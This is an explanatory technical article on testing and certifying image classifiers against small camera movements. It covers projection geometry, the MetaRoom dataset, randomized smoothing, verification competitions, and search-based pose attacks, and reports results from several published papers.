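# Robustness of image classifiers to one-axis camera motion: tests and certificates

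## How a moving camera changes an image, and what it means to certify a prediction

An image classifier is a computer program, today nearly always a neural network, that assigns an image one label from a fixed list, such as "book" or "wine glass". It is robust to a kind of change if its label stays the same when the image changes in that way. For example, a robot's camera may move slightly because the arm, wheeled base or drone carrying it vibrates, drifts or stops just short of its target. These errors in position or angle change the image but not the object in view, so the correct label stays the same. Researchers can test a classifier's robustness to such movements by taking or computing images from many nearby camera poses (positions and orientations) and checking the label each time. They can also look for a certificate, which is a proof that the label stays the same at every pose within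 a stated range.

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Certification of Visual Perception Models via Camera Motion Smoothing*, ran such a test on a real robot. They put a camera on the hand of a robot arm and trained a network to classify six small objects, including a star, an oval and a trapezoid, from images taken about 40 cm away. The network labelled 95 of 114 test poses correctly (83.3 percent). Then they shifted the camera sideways by up to 1.25 cm in either direction and tried ten positions around each pose. The network was right at all ten positions for only 87 poses (76.3 percent), so at least eight poses it had first labelled correctly were mislabelled after a shift. When the camera instead turned left or right by up to 2.5 degrees, it was right at all ten positions for 74.6 percent of the poses.

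The robot experiment tested ten positions and included no proof about the rest. Such a proof requires using geometry to work out what the camera would record at every pose in between.

### From a point in the room to a pixel

The usual starting point is the pinhole camera, an idealised camera in which light from each point of the scene travels in a straight line through a tiny hole onto a flat image. Take a point P = (X, Y, Z), with distances in metres from the camera: X to the right, Y downwards, Z along the viewing direction. Z is the depth of the point. An object twice as far away looks half as big, so the point's place in the image depends on the ratios X/Z and Y/Z. To get pixels, multiply by the focal length and add the coordinates of the image centre:

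u = fx · X/Z + cx  
v = fy · Y/Z + cy

Here u and v are the horizontal and vertical pixel coordinates, fx and fy are the focal length in pixels, and (cx, cy) is the pixel that lies straight ahead. These four numbers belong to the camera and do not change when it moves. The intrinsic matrix K holds them:

```
    | fx  0   cx |
K = | 0   fy  cy |
    | 0   0   1  |
```

Multiplying K by P and dividing the result by Z gives (u, v, 1), which is the pair of formulas above in one line.

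Now let the camera move. It shifts by a translation t = (tx, ty, tz) and turns by a rotation, which a 3 by 3 matrix R describes. The point has stayed where it was, but its coordinates as measured from the camera are new. Subtract the shift, undo the turn, and they come out as R⁻¹(P − t). The third of these coordinates is the new depth D, and the projection becomes

(u, v, 1) = K R⁻¹ (P − t) / D.

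Several points may project to the same pixel, such as a spot on a mug and a spot on the wall behind it, so the projection alone doesn't determine the pixel's colour. Hu and colleagues represent the scene as a point cloud, a dense set of coloured 3D points. They round each projected position down to a whole pixel and give each pixel the colour of the point in it with the smallest depth. In computer graphics, this rule is called z-buffering.

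This rule matters for proofs because, as the camera moves, a pixel's colour stays constant while one point is in front and jumps when another takes over. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024) describe this behaviour in *Pixel-wise Smoothing for Certified Robustness against Camera Motion Perturbations*. A physical sensor behaves differently because it gathers light over the whole area of each pixel, and the paper lists the difference between z-buffering and real imaging among its limitations. A proof about computed images therefore applies to a real camera only as far as the computed and real images agree.

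### Six motions, one at a time

A camera pose has six coordinates, three for position and three for orientation. Relative camera motion is the change from the pose at which the original image was taken. Hu and colleagues call this motion one-axis when only one of its six coordinates is non-zero. The range of motion is then an interval, such as −5 cm to +5 cm, whose half-width is the radius.

For each axis, setting the other five coordinates to zero reduces the general projection to a short formula. The angle θ is how far the camera turns.

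| Motion | New depth D | u − cx | v − cy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sideways translation (Tx) | Z | fx (X − tx) / Z | fy Y / Z |
| Vertical translation (Ty) | Z | fx X / Z | fy (Y − ty) / Z |
| Depth translation (Tz) | Z − tz | fx X / (Z − tz) | fy Y / (Z − tz) |
| Pitch, up or down (Rx) | Z cos θ − Y sin θ | fx X / D | fy (Y cos θ + Z sin θ) / D |
| Yaw, left or right (Ry) | Z cos θ + X sin θ | fx (X cos θ − Z sin θ) / D | fy Y / D |
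| Roll, around the viewing direction (Rz) | Z | fx (X cos θ + Y sin θ) / Z | fy (Y cos θ − X sin θ) / Z |

The last entry differs from the published one. In the appendix of the 2022 paper, the term X sin θ has a plus sign, and the 2024 paper repeats it, but the general rotation matrix in the 2022 appendix gives a minus sign. The plus sign cannot describe a rotation, because at 7 degrees it would stretch the image by about 11 percent along one diagonal and shrink it by about 13 percent along the other. It looks like a typo. The proof behind the 2022 certificates uses the rotation matrix itself, so the plus sign does not affect that proof.

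One-axis motion excludes combined movements, such as a camera shifting 5 cm sideways and also yawing by 2.5 degrees. A certificate for the shift and a certificate for the yaw cannot be added together to cover both, because each starts from the original image, and the camera records a different image after the shift.

Some numbers give a feel for the sizes involved. Suppose the focal length is 500 pixels and the object stands 2.8 m away.

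- A sideways shift of 5 cm moves the object's image by 500 × 0.05 / 2.8, or about 8.9 pixels. A vertical shift of 5 cm does the same in the other direction.
- A yaw of 2.5 degrees moves the centre of the image by 500 × tan 2.5°, about 21.8 pixels. Pitch is again the same, up or down.
- A move of 10 cm towards the object pushes everything at that depth outwards from the centre. A point 100 pixels out ends up at 100 × 2.8 / 2.7, so it moves about 3.7 pixels.
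- A roll of 7 degrees swings a point 100 pixels from the centre along a circle, by about 12.2 pixels in a straight line.

Hu and colleagues used these radii in simulation in 2022. The size of a radius is a poor guide to how much it changes the image. The 10 cm approach has the smallest effect, even though it sounds like the largest movement. An object 20 cm wide in the middle of the image spans about 36 pixels at this distance, and the approach moves each of its edges by less than one pixel. The 2.5 degrees of yaw move the same object sideways by more than half its width.

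### Why translation depends on depth and rotation does not

Dividing the top and bottom of the yaw formula in the table by Z leaves only X/Z and the angle, and the point's position in the original image gives X/Z. Two points on the same line of sight, one near and one far, therefore share a pixel both before and after the turn. The same holds for pitch and roll. When a camera turns about its own centre, the new image can be computed from the old one, except for the strip that comes into view at the edge.

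When the camera translates, the division does not remove Z. The sideways formula becomes fx · X/Z − fx · tx/Z, and the second term still depends on Z. The 5 cm shift that moves an object at 2.8 m by 8.9 pixels moves a wall at 5.8 m by only 4.3. The object therefore moves relative to the wall in the image, covering some of it and uncovering parts that the original image did not contain. Those parts cannot be recovered from that image alone.

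Depth also explains why the robot arm had trouble with such a small shift. When the camera is 40 cm from the object, a sideways movement of 1.25 cm has the same effect on the object's image as a movement of almost 9 cm at 2.8 m.

Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, reach the same split from the theory of flat scenes. Their formula for a homography, the 3 by 3 matrix that maps one view of a flat surface to another, contains the translation t only as t/d, where d is the distance to the surface. Without translation, d drops out and the formula holds for scenes of any shape. So proving a statement about translation requires knowing the scene's depth, either from a full 3D model or from an assumption about the scene's shape.

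### The MetaRoom dataset

For their 2022 experiments, Hu and colleagues built MetaRoom, a full 3D model of a room made in the robot simulator Webots. A small table in the middle of the room holds one of 20 everyday objects, such as an apple or a wine glass. For each object, the dataset contains a point cloud of the whole room with a density of 2.5 mm, the camera poses and the intrinsic matrix. Later work on certificates for camera motion has also used MetaRoom.

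The test set has 120 poses, six for each object. In all of them, the camera is 2.8 m from the centre at a pitch of 10 degrees with no roll, and the six yaw angles are evenly spaced around the circle. The training poses are random, between 2.3 and 2.9 m from the centre, and at least 15 degrees away from any yaw, pitch or roll angle in the test poses. This gap is meant to make the network generalise to new views instead of memorising old ones. Each test image accounts for about 0.8 percentage points of accuracy, so a difference of one or two points between two methods amounts to about one or two images.

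The main text of the paper gives the room's size as 3 m by 3 m, but the appendix gives it as 6 m by 6 m. Only the larger figure can be right, because a camera 2.8 m from the centre would be outside a 3 m room.

The test images are small, 160 by 90 pixels, with a focal length of about 386 pixels. At 2.8 m, one pixel covers about 7 mm of the object, so the cloud has roughly three points across each pixel and leaves few holes. The 5 cm sideways shift moves the object 6.9 pixels in the image, and the 2.5 degree yaw moves it 16.9 pixels, about a tenth of the image's width.

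The room is also easier than a real one because its surfaces don't reflect. The proofs assume that each point in the cloud has the same colour from every angle, so Hu and colleagues gave the walls, floor, ceiling, door, window and table a rough texture to avoid reflections. A glossy table top would break that assumption because its colour would change with the angle of view.

### Testing, certifying and three measures of accuracy

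Write x for the original image, φ(x, α) for the image after the camera motion α, and g for the classifier. The aim of certification is to show that

g(φ(x, α)) = g(x) for every α within the radius.

A test cannot show that a prediction holds at every camera position in an interval, because the interval contains infinitely many positions and a test can check only some of them. A hundred positions spread evenly over a range of 10 cm lie about a millimetre apart. Even at this spacing, some pixels jump from one colour to another between neighbouring positions, and the test does not check the images there. A test can find a failure, however, and one failing pose is enough to rule out a certificate for that image at that radius.

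The equation demands only that the label stays the same. A classifier that calls every image a rubber duck satisfies it perfectly. Reports on robustness therefore combine stability with correctness, in three measures:

- Benign accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly with the camera at rest.
- Empirical robust accuracy is the share that it labels correctly at every pose the testers tried.
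- Certified accuracy is the share that it labels correctly and for which a certificate exists at the stated radius.

In their 2022 paper, Hu and colleagues took a ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer network, and applied randomized smoothing, a method that averages the network's outputs over many random camera motions. Without any perturbation, the smoothed classifier correctly labelled 107 of the 120 MetaRoom test images, or 89.2 percent. For yaw of up to 2.5 degrees, it labelled 105 images correctly at all poses when tested on five poses per image, and 97 when tested on a hundred. It was certified correct over the whole yaw range for 85 images.

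Empirical robust accuracy can only fall as testers try more poses, so it is an upper limit on true robust accuracy. Certified accuracy is a lower limit. In this case, leaving sampling error aside, between 85 and 97 images have no failing pose, and for the 12 images in between there is neither a counterexample nor a proof. A narrow gap means that the two methods have nearly determined the true value. A wide gap may mean that the classifier fails at poses the test missed, or just that the proof technique is weak, and the two accuracies alone are not enough to tell which.

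### What kind of guarantee a certificate gives

A certification method can err by certifying an image that has a failing pose or by not certifying one that has none. The survey *SoK: Certified Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020) sorts methods by these errors.

A deterministic certificate is never false, because it rests on mathematical bounds on the network's output and involves no sampling. A probabilistic certificate may be false, with a small probability stated in advance. The 2022 certificates are probabilistic. Each rests on 1,000 random camera motions and holds with 99 percent confidence, so in the worst case about one attempt in a hundred produces a false certificate. That rate may be acceptable for comparing classifiers but is harder to defend for an aircraft.

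Completeness concerns the second error. Given enough time, a complete verifier either proves the property or finds a counterexample, so its failure to certify means that a counterexample exists. An incomplete verifier may stop without doing either. Complete verification can take a lot of computing time because the problem is NP-complete, meaning that no known algorithm has a running time that stays manageable for all large networks. Li, Xie and Li add that, unless P = NP, no fast method can guarantee even a fixed fraction of the radius that a complete verifier would certify.

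In practice, complete tools run under a time limit. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a yearly competition for verification software in which a tool earns ten points for a proof or a counterexample, gets nothing for "unknown" or a timeout, and loses 150 for a wrong answer. One benchmark, which comes from MetaRoom, has 100 problems on depth translation and yaw. The three best tools each proved 93 of them and found counterexamples for 6, leaving one open.

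The score is impressive, but the problems are tiny. The images measure 32 by 56 pixels, the networks have four or six layers, and typical radii are 0.01 mm and 0.00025 degrees, one ten-thousandth of the 10 cm and 2.5 degrees in the 2022 paper. Ladner and colleagues report that the benchmark replaces the camera motion with a lower and an upper bound for every pixel, and the tools then let each pixel vary freely between its bounds. A proof for this larger set of images also covers the camera motion, but a counterexample may combine pixel values that no single camera pose would produce.

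## Threat models: changes to pixels, to the flat image and to the camera

Any proof of robustness, like the ones in the competition, covers a specific set of changes to the input image. Researchers call this set the threat model, whether they are testing a classifier or certifying it.

Write the original image x as a list of numbers from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness), one for each pixel and colour channel. Three threat models then look like this:

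- A norm ball contains every image x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε. Under the L2 norm, the size of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Under the L-infinity norm, it is the largest single entry.
- A set of 2D transformations contains the images T(x, κ), where κ runs over the allowed rotation angles, shifts or scale factors. T treats the image like a printed photograph that someone turns, slides or enlarges.
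- One-axis camera motion gives the images φ(x, α) with −r ≤ α ≤ r, where α is the camera's shift or turn and r is the radius.

A colour image of 32 by 56 pixels consists of 5,376 numbers. In a norm ball, all of them can change at once and in any combination. Rotating, shifting and scaling the flat image takes four numbers, and one-axis camera motion takes one. As the camera moves, the image traces a curve through a space of 5,376 dimensions, or makes a series of small jumps if the images come from a point cloud. Durand and colleagues draw natural images as a curved surface in this space and the norm ball as a small sphere around the original image. Rotations of the image and changes of viewpoint are paths along the surface that soon leave the sphere. A sphere big enough to contain these paths would also contain a great many images that no camera movement produces.

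A norm ball usually models an attacker who edits the image after the camera has recorded it, making changes too small for a person to notice. An attacker can also rotate an image, but 2D transformations often come from ordinary processing. *Lost in Translation* (2024) studies one such case. A standard procedure resizes photographs to 256 by 256 pixels and keeps the central 224 by 224. If this crop moves one pixel to the right, the image loses its leftmost column and gains a new one on the right, much as if the camera had turned very slightly.

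Camera motion is usually unintentional, as when a motor vibrates or a technician mounts the camera half a degree off. Hu and colleagues still define it as an attack, in which the classifier fails if it misclassifies the image from any pose in the range. A certificate covers every image in the set, so it holds whatever caused the motion. Without a certificate, the cause matters, because an attacker would look for a single bad pose that vibration may hardly ever reach.

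### Certifying against changes to pixels

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a guarantee for L2 balls on which the camera-motion work builds. Start with any network f, the base classifier. Add random Gaussian (bell-curve) noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, note the label that f gives, and repeat many times. The smoothed classifier g returns the most frequent label:

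g(x) = the class c for which P(f(x + noise) = c) is highest.

Call that class A. Let pA be a lower bound on its probability, and pB an upper bound on the probability of every other class. Then g returns A for every image whose L2 distance from x is less than

R = σ/2 · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

The function Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, the radius is 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16.

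The proof makes no assumption about how the network works inside. Picture the noisy copies of x as a round cloud, of which f labels at least a share pA as A. Changing the image by δ moves the whole cloud a distance ‖δ‖. How much of A's share can this cost? An argument like the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, gives the worst case. It is a classifier whose boundary is a flat wall at right angles to δ, with class A on the side that the cloud is leaving. A's probability then drops to

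Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ)

and no arrangement of the classes can push it lower. By the same reasoning, a rival's probability can rise to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + ‖δ‖/σ). A stays ahead as long as the first expression is larger than the second, and solving for ‖δ‖ gives the formula for R. The flat-wall classifier also shows that the bound is tight. It has the same pA and pB, and it changes its answer just beyond R, so nobody can prove a larger radius from these two probabilities alone.

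Nobody can compute the probabilities exactly for a real network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate them from random samples. This makes the certificate probabilistic and limits its radius. Even if f gives the same label to all of 100,000 noisy copies, we can conclude with 99.9 percent confidence only that pA is at least 0.99993, which gives a radius of about 3.8σ, or 1.9 for σ = 0.5.

More noise gives a larger certified radius but lowers accuracy. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the smoothed classifier with σ = 0.25 correctly classified 67 percent of unperturbed images and had a certified accuracy of 49 percent at radius 0.5. With σ = 1.0, it correctly classified 44 percent of them, and its certified accuracy at radius 3.0 was 12 percent. Cohen and colleagues note that an L2 change of 1.0 can shift one pixel by 255 brightness levels, its full range, or 1,000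 pixels by 8 levels each.

### What a one-pixel shift costs

Suppose an image has 32 rows, like those in the competition benchmark, and a vertical edge between pure black and pure white runs from top to bottom. Moving the edge sideways by one pixel changes one pixel in every row from 0 to 1, so the L2 change is √32, about 5.7, in a single channel and √96, about 9.8, across three colour channels. The single-channel change is nearly five times the radius of 1.16 from the example above, and the three-channel change is more than eight times that radius.

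If the benchmark images show the same field of view as the original MetaRoom images, one pixel corresponds to a sideways camera shift of about 2 cm at a distance of 2.8 m, or to a yaw of about 0.4 degrees. Both are well below the 5 cm and 2.5 degrees of the 2022 experiments.

Shifting a fainter edge changes the image less than shifting a full-contrast one. The shift stays within the radius of 1.16 if the brightness difference across the edge is below about 21 percent of the full range in one channel, or 12 percent in three. But an object has a left and a right edge, and moving both multiplies the change by √2.

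Increasing the noise doesn't solve the problem. Even with 100,000 unanimous samples, the noise needs a standard deviation σ of about 1.5 to cover a change of 5.7, and about 2.6 to cover 9.8. Both values are larger than the whole range from black to white.

A sharper image does not help either. Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images tolerate more noise before their content is lost. If an image has twice as many rows and columns, averaging each block of four pixels halves the noise, so σ and the radius can roughly double. But the same camera movement now shifts an edge by two pixels instead of one, and the edge is twice as many pixels tall, so the L2 change also doubles.

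The mismatch is even greater under the L-infinity norm. Shifting a full-contrast edge changes some pixels by 1, and a ball of that radius contains every possible image. Even at radius 0.5, a classifier cannot have certificates for both a picture of an apple and a picture of a wine glass, because a uniform mid-grey image is within 0.5 of every image and would need both labels.

The classifier may well give the shifted image the same label as the original, but the norm-ball certificate is no evidence that it does.

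### Rotating, shifting and scaling the flat image

If a photograph of a car is rotated by 10 degrees, it still shows a car, as Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020) point out in *TSS*, although nearly all its pixel values may have changed. Because the pixel changes can have a large norm, the solution is to certify robustness over a range of angles instead of a range of pixel changes.

In *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, Balunović, Baader and colleagues (2019) did this deterministically with a system called DeepG. To find a pixel's value in the rotated image, one rotates its position back into the original, where it usually lands between pixels, and blends the four nearest values by bilinear interpolation. Each pixel's value is therefore a function of the angle φ, and DeepG bounds that function above and below with straight lines.

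One of their examples follows a single pixel of a handwritten digit as the digit turns by anything from 0 to 45 degrees (0 to 0.785 radians):

1. DeepG samples five angles and finds the best straight line that lies below all five pixel values. This is 1.07 − 0.90φ.
2. The line may still cut through the true curve between the samples. From a limit on how fast the pixel value can change, DeepG calculates that the line is too high by at most 0.08, with a tolerance of 0.02.
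3. It lowers the line by 0.10. The result, 0.97 − 0.90φ, is a valid lower bound at every angle in the range.

A second line bounds the pixel from above, and a neural network verifier receives both lines for every pixel. Since all the lines depend on the same angle, the pixels can't vary as independently as they could with fixed bounds. Later work replaced the single lines with piecewise-linear bounds, which fit more closely.

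In *Certified geometric robustness*, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), from Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, keep DeepG's mathematics but replace its step-by-step searches with formulas that a graphics processor evaluates in parallel. For handwritten digits rotated by up to 30 degrees either way, both versions certified 98 percent of the test images, but the time per image fell from 211 seconds to 0.40. Part of the speedup comes from hardware, since the older program ran on an ordinary processor. Larger images remain difficult, and on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs, the new version certified 18 percent of the images for rotations of up to 5 degrees, using a network with no special training for rotation.

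The probabilistic approach extends smoothing to the angle. *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2020) applies random rotations or shifts instead of adding noise to pixels, and certifies a range of angles or distances. The smoothing proof requires an attack followed by a random rotation to equal one rotation by the sum of the two angles. This fails on a pixel grid because each rotation interpolates between pixels, so rotating an image twice blends them twice. Fischer and colleagues therefore bound the interpolation error and offer three kinds of guarantee, depending on how they obtain the bound.

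Li and colleagues based their theory on this distinction. They call a transformation resolvable if applying it twice is the same as applying it once with another parameter. Brightness changes and Gaussian blur are resolvable, while rotation and scaling need an extra bound on the error. With such a bound, they certified 30.4 percent accuracy on ImageNet for rotations of up to 30 degrees in either direction. Later work on smoothing over camera poses used the same distinction.

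### Parallax, occlusion and perspective

Some camera motions have the same effect as a 2D transformation of the image. If the focal length is the same in both directions, roll only rotates the image about its centre. If the whole scene is a flat wall facing the camera, moving the camera sideways shifts the image, and moving it towards the wall enlarges the image. A 2D certificate could cover these cases if it also handled the edges of the image correctly.

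Most real scenes have depth, so when the camera shifts, near objects move further across the image than distant ones (parallax). Sliding the whole image by one amount can't reproduce this. The shift also uncovers parts of the background that near objects had hidden (occlusion). A 2D transformation can't fill these in, because it only moves and blends the values in the original image.

Perspective is the subtler difference. Rotations, shifts and scalings are affine transformations, which keep parallel lines parallel. But when a camera yaws, the projection formula divides by a depth that varies across the image, so parallel lines can start to converge. The effect is small at these radii. For a yaw of 2.5 degrees in MetaRoom, the centre of the image moves by 16.9 pixels, and points at the same height on the two sides move by 17.4 and 17.7, so a plain shift is wrong by less than a pixel. This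 is a very good approximation, and it supports the comparison in *Lost in Translation* between a moved cut-out and a turned camera. It isn't a proof, though, because a half-pixel error along a sharp edge can change the image by more than the L2 radius of 1.16.

*Robustness Certification for Point Cloud Models* (2021) extends DeepG to 3D rotation, shearing, tapering and twisting, but not to camera motion. Its classifiers take the 3D points themselves as input, so each point moves independently of the others and no point can hide another. An image classifier receives only the projection, where several points can fall on the same pixel and one hides the rest. This makes camera motion hard to certify.

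### Motion blur is a different threat

A camera that moves while its shutter is open records a smear. *GeoBlur* (2026), a method for recovering camera geometry from one blurred photograph, uses the standard model of a blurred image as the sum of all the instantaneous images during the exposure, plus sensor noise. In the one-axis threat model, each image is sharp and taken from one new pose. A blurred image is an average of many images on the curve of single-pose images, and usually doesn't lie on that curve. A classifier could be right about the image from every pose and still be wrong about their average, so a certificate for camera motion doesn't cover blur.

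In *Watch out! Motion is Blurring the Vision of Your Deep Neural Networks*, Guo, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2020) describe an attacker who adds motion blur by tampering with the camera hardware or the image software. They warn that blur from ordinary movement also puts networks at risk.

In *Verification of Neural Networks Against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels*, Brückner and Lomuscio (2025) formulate blur as a verification problem using a kernel, a small grid of weights that replaces each pixel with a weighted sum of itself and its neighbours. For the smallest diagonal blur, a number z between 0 and 1 sets the strength. The pixel itself has weight 1 − 2z/3, and its two neighbours along the diagonal have weight z/3 each. At z = 0 the image is unchanged, and at z = 1 each pixel becomes an equal mix of the three.

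Every pixel value is then a linear function of z, so the threat model is a straight line in the space of images. The verifier can represent this line exactly, without the enclosing lines that a rotation needs. Brückner and Lomuscio tested a ResNet-18 on 50 correctly classified 32-pixel-wide photographs from CIFAR-10. With a full-strength blur and a three-pixel kernel, they proved robustness for 35 to 42 images, depending on the direction of the blur. With a nine-pixel kernel, more than a quarter of the image's width, they proved it for 17 to 21. For all the other images, the verifier found a blur that changed the label.

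They also tried an older method that lets each pixel vary independently between the lowest and highest values in its neighbourhood. It proved nothing for any of the 50 images, even with the smallest kernel. This larger set contains the blurred images, but it also contains images that no single blur could produce, and the network failed on those. The competition's MetaRoom benchmark relies on similar independent bounds, though for far smaller changes.

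The blur model applies one kernel to the whole image, so everything smears equally. That suits a small yaw better than a roll, where the smear grows towards the edges, or a sideways movement past a nearby object.

*Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) checks driving controllers over ranges of vertical motion blur, in less than a second per check. A summary of *Certified Training for Convolutional Perturbations*, published on the website Situational Intelligence in July 2026, gives blur from a shaking camera as the motivation. Certified training means training a network so that a verifier can prove more about it.

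### What the proof takes as known about the scene

Norm-ball perturbations and 2D transformations require only the image. Modeling camera motion also requires geometric information, and methods differ in how much they need.

| Known about the scene | What someone must supply | Where it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Full point cloud | Coloured 3D points for every surface that could come into view | Gaps in the cloud, shiny surfaces, objects moved since the scan |
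| One depth frame | One image with a depth for each pixel | Surfaces hidden from the original pose |
| Flat surface | The surface's distance and orientation | Anything that stands out from the surface or in front of it |
| Nothing beyond the image and the camera's intrinsic matrix | No scene geometry, but the camera may only turn | The strip that comes into view at the edge |

The full point cloud is the most faithful option but requires the most resources. A cloud of the whole room, like the one Hu and colleagues built for MetaRoom, supplies the surfaces that a single photograph lacks. However, the certificate then applies only to places that someone has already scanned, so it doesn't cover a robot entering an unfamiliar room.

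That cost was one reason for the 2024 paper, in which Hu and colleagues also develop a version that needs only one depth frame. The frame can come from two cameras side by side, a depth sensor or a network that estimates depth from a single photograph. The last option is the cheapest but the least reliable, because the proof about the classifier then depends on the accuracy of the depth network. A single frame from any of these sources has no points for surfaces hidden from the original camera pose. Hu and colleagues therefore assume a limit on how far the projected positions of unseen points can lie from those of seen points.

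Durand and colleagues instead assume that the part of the scene that matters is flat and that nothing blocks it as the camera moves. This is reasonable for a runway, a road marking or a traffic sign, but much less so for a wine glass on a table. With these assumptions, they need only the distance and orientation of one plane, not a 3D model.

An error in the assumed distance causes a proportional error in the certified radius. The flat-scene formula depends on translation only through the ratio t/d, so a certificate for a shift of 5 cm at an assumed distance of 2.8 m covers ratios up to about 0.018. If the surface is actually 10 percent closer, at 2.52 m, the same certificate covers a shift of only 4.5 cm.

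## Tests that search for camera poses at which the prediction fails

The result of a camera-motion test depends heavily on how testers choose poses, because a weak search makes a fragile classifier look robust.

### Why a grid beats the gradient

The usual attack on an image's pixels follows the gradient of the classifier's loss, a number that grows as the network's probability for the correct label falls. The attacker computes which small change to the input raises the loss fastest, makes that change, and repeats.

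Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, applied the same idea to rotations and shifts of the flat image. They allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of about 10 percent of the image size, and compared three search methods. The gradient attack took 200 steps from a random start. The grid search tried all 775 combinations of 31 angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts. The third method tried ten random transformations. The table gives the percentage of test images that a standard network still labelled correctly.

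| Search | MNIST (digits) | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No transformation | 99.3 | 92.6 | 76.0 |
| Gradient, 200 steps | 79.8 | 62.7 | 63.1 |
| Ten random tries | 73.3 | 20.1 | 47.8 |
| Grid of 775 | 26.0 | 2.8 | 31.4 |

Engstrom and colleagues found that the worst of ten random rotations and shifts lowered accuracy more than 200 steps of gradient ascent did. They plotted the loss against angle and shift and found many low local maxima, so gradient ascent gets stuck at the nearest one. On the digit images, the loss also had large flat regions with no gradient to follow. When the attacker can change every pixel freely, the local maxima tend to have similar losses, so it hardly matters which one the attack reaches.

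The angles at which a network misclassifies a single ImageNet photograph are also scattered. The network may be wrong at one angle, right a little further on, and then wrong again.

A grid search is practical only because there are so few parameters. Five values for each of three parameters make 125 combinations, and five for each of the six pose coordinates make 15,625. No computer could test every combination of five values for each of the 5,376 pixel values in a small colour image. One-axis motion needs the least computation, since a hundred poses already make a fairly fine grid. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) reports that a finer grid of 7,500 image rotations and shifts lowered accuracy only slightly compared with a coarser one.

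Gradient methods become attractive again when the transformation has more parameters. *Geometric robustness of deep networks* (Kanbak, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2017) introduced ManiFool, which keeps only the part of the gradient that an image transformation can produce, takes a step, and repeats until the label changes. The paper compared ManiFool with Manitest, an older grid-search method, by the average size of the smallest label-changing transformation each found, so a lower score is better. For shifts, rotation and scaling together, ManiFool scored 1.26 in 3.1 seconds per image and Manitest scored 1.25 in 29.5 seconds. For shifts alone, which have two parameters, ManiFool scored 1.68 and Manitest 1.54, and both took under three seconds. The gradient method was therefore less accurate and hardly any faster with two parameters, and there is little reason to expect it to do better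 with one parameter.

Hu and colleagues note that gradient attacks cannot be applied directly to camera motion. Images computed from a point cloud change only in jumps as the camera moves, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives the attacker no direction to search in.

### Five poses and a hundred poses

In their 2022 simulations, Hu and colleagues tried 5 and then 100 poses around each of the 120 MetaRoom test images. They tested ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, each as a base classifier and as a smoothed one.

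They also trained each network both without augmentation (plain training) and with images from random camera motions along the tested axis (augmented training). The standard deviation of these motions equaled the test radius. The table shows results for the augmented networks. Each cell gives benign accuracy, then empirical robust accuracy over 100 poses, both in percent.

| Motion and radius | ResNet-18, base | ResNet-18, smoothed | ResNet-50, base | ResNet-50, smoothed |
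|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sideways, 5 cm | 92.5 → 78.5 | 90.0 → 86.7 | 88.3 → 63.3 | 86.7 → 80.0 |
| Vertical, 5 cm | 92.5 → 80.8 | 89.2 → 84.2 | 91.7 → 84.2 | 94.2 → 90.8 |
| Depth, 10 cm | 85.8 → 75.8 | 84.2 → 81.7 | 87.5 → 77.5 | 86.7 → 82.5 |
| Pitch, 2.5° | 97.5 → 90.8 | 95.0 → 89.2 | 92.5 → 85.0 | 94.2 → 91.7 |
| Yaw, 2.5° | 91.7 → 86.7 | 92.5 → 92.5 | 97.5 → 93.3 | 99.2 → 98.3 |
| Roll, 7° | 93.3 → 87.5 | 95.8 → 89.2 | 93.3 → 86.7 | 95.0 → 91.7 |

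The worst case is the base ResNet-50 under sideways translation. It labelled 106 images correctly with the camera at rest, but only 76 at all hundred positions. The smoothed version labelled 104 correctly at rest and 96 at all hundred positions.

Smoothing gave higher robust accuracy in eleven of the twelve comparisons. The exception is ResNet-18 under pitch, where the base classifier classified 109 images correctly at all poses and the smoothed one 107. Hu and colleagues write that smoothing helped on all axes, which overlooks this case, though a difference of two images is too small to prove much. Smoothing changed benign accuracy only slightly, by one to four images, lowering it in five of the six comparisons for translation and raising it in five of the six for rotation.

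Plainly trained networks were much more fragile. Under pitch, the accuracy of the base ResNet-50 fell from 76.7 to 46.7 percent, and smoothing raised its accuracy under pitch to 69.2 percent. Across all axes and both networks, smoothing a plainly trained network raised its robust accuracy by 5 to 22.5 percentage points. Augmentation alone reduced ResNet-18's drop under yaw from 22.5 points to 5. Under sideways translation, ResNet-50 lost 25 points with or without augmentation, but the augmented network started from a higher accuracy.

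Sideways translation lowered the augmented networks' accuracy far more than yaw did, although it moves the object by only 6.9 pixels, against 16.9 for yaw. Parallax could be the reason, but vertical translation also produces parallax, and it lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by only 7.5 points. Chance in training may matter just as much. A plainly trained ResNet-18 should have the same benign accuracy for every axis, because benign accuracy is measured before the camera moves. It ranges from 80.0 to 91.7 percent, perhaps because each axis had its own training run. Comparisons between axes are therefore less reliable than comparisons between a base classifier and its smoothed version, and these results are weak evidence that sideways translation is the most dangerous motion.

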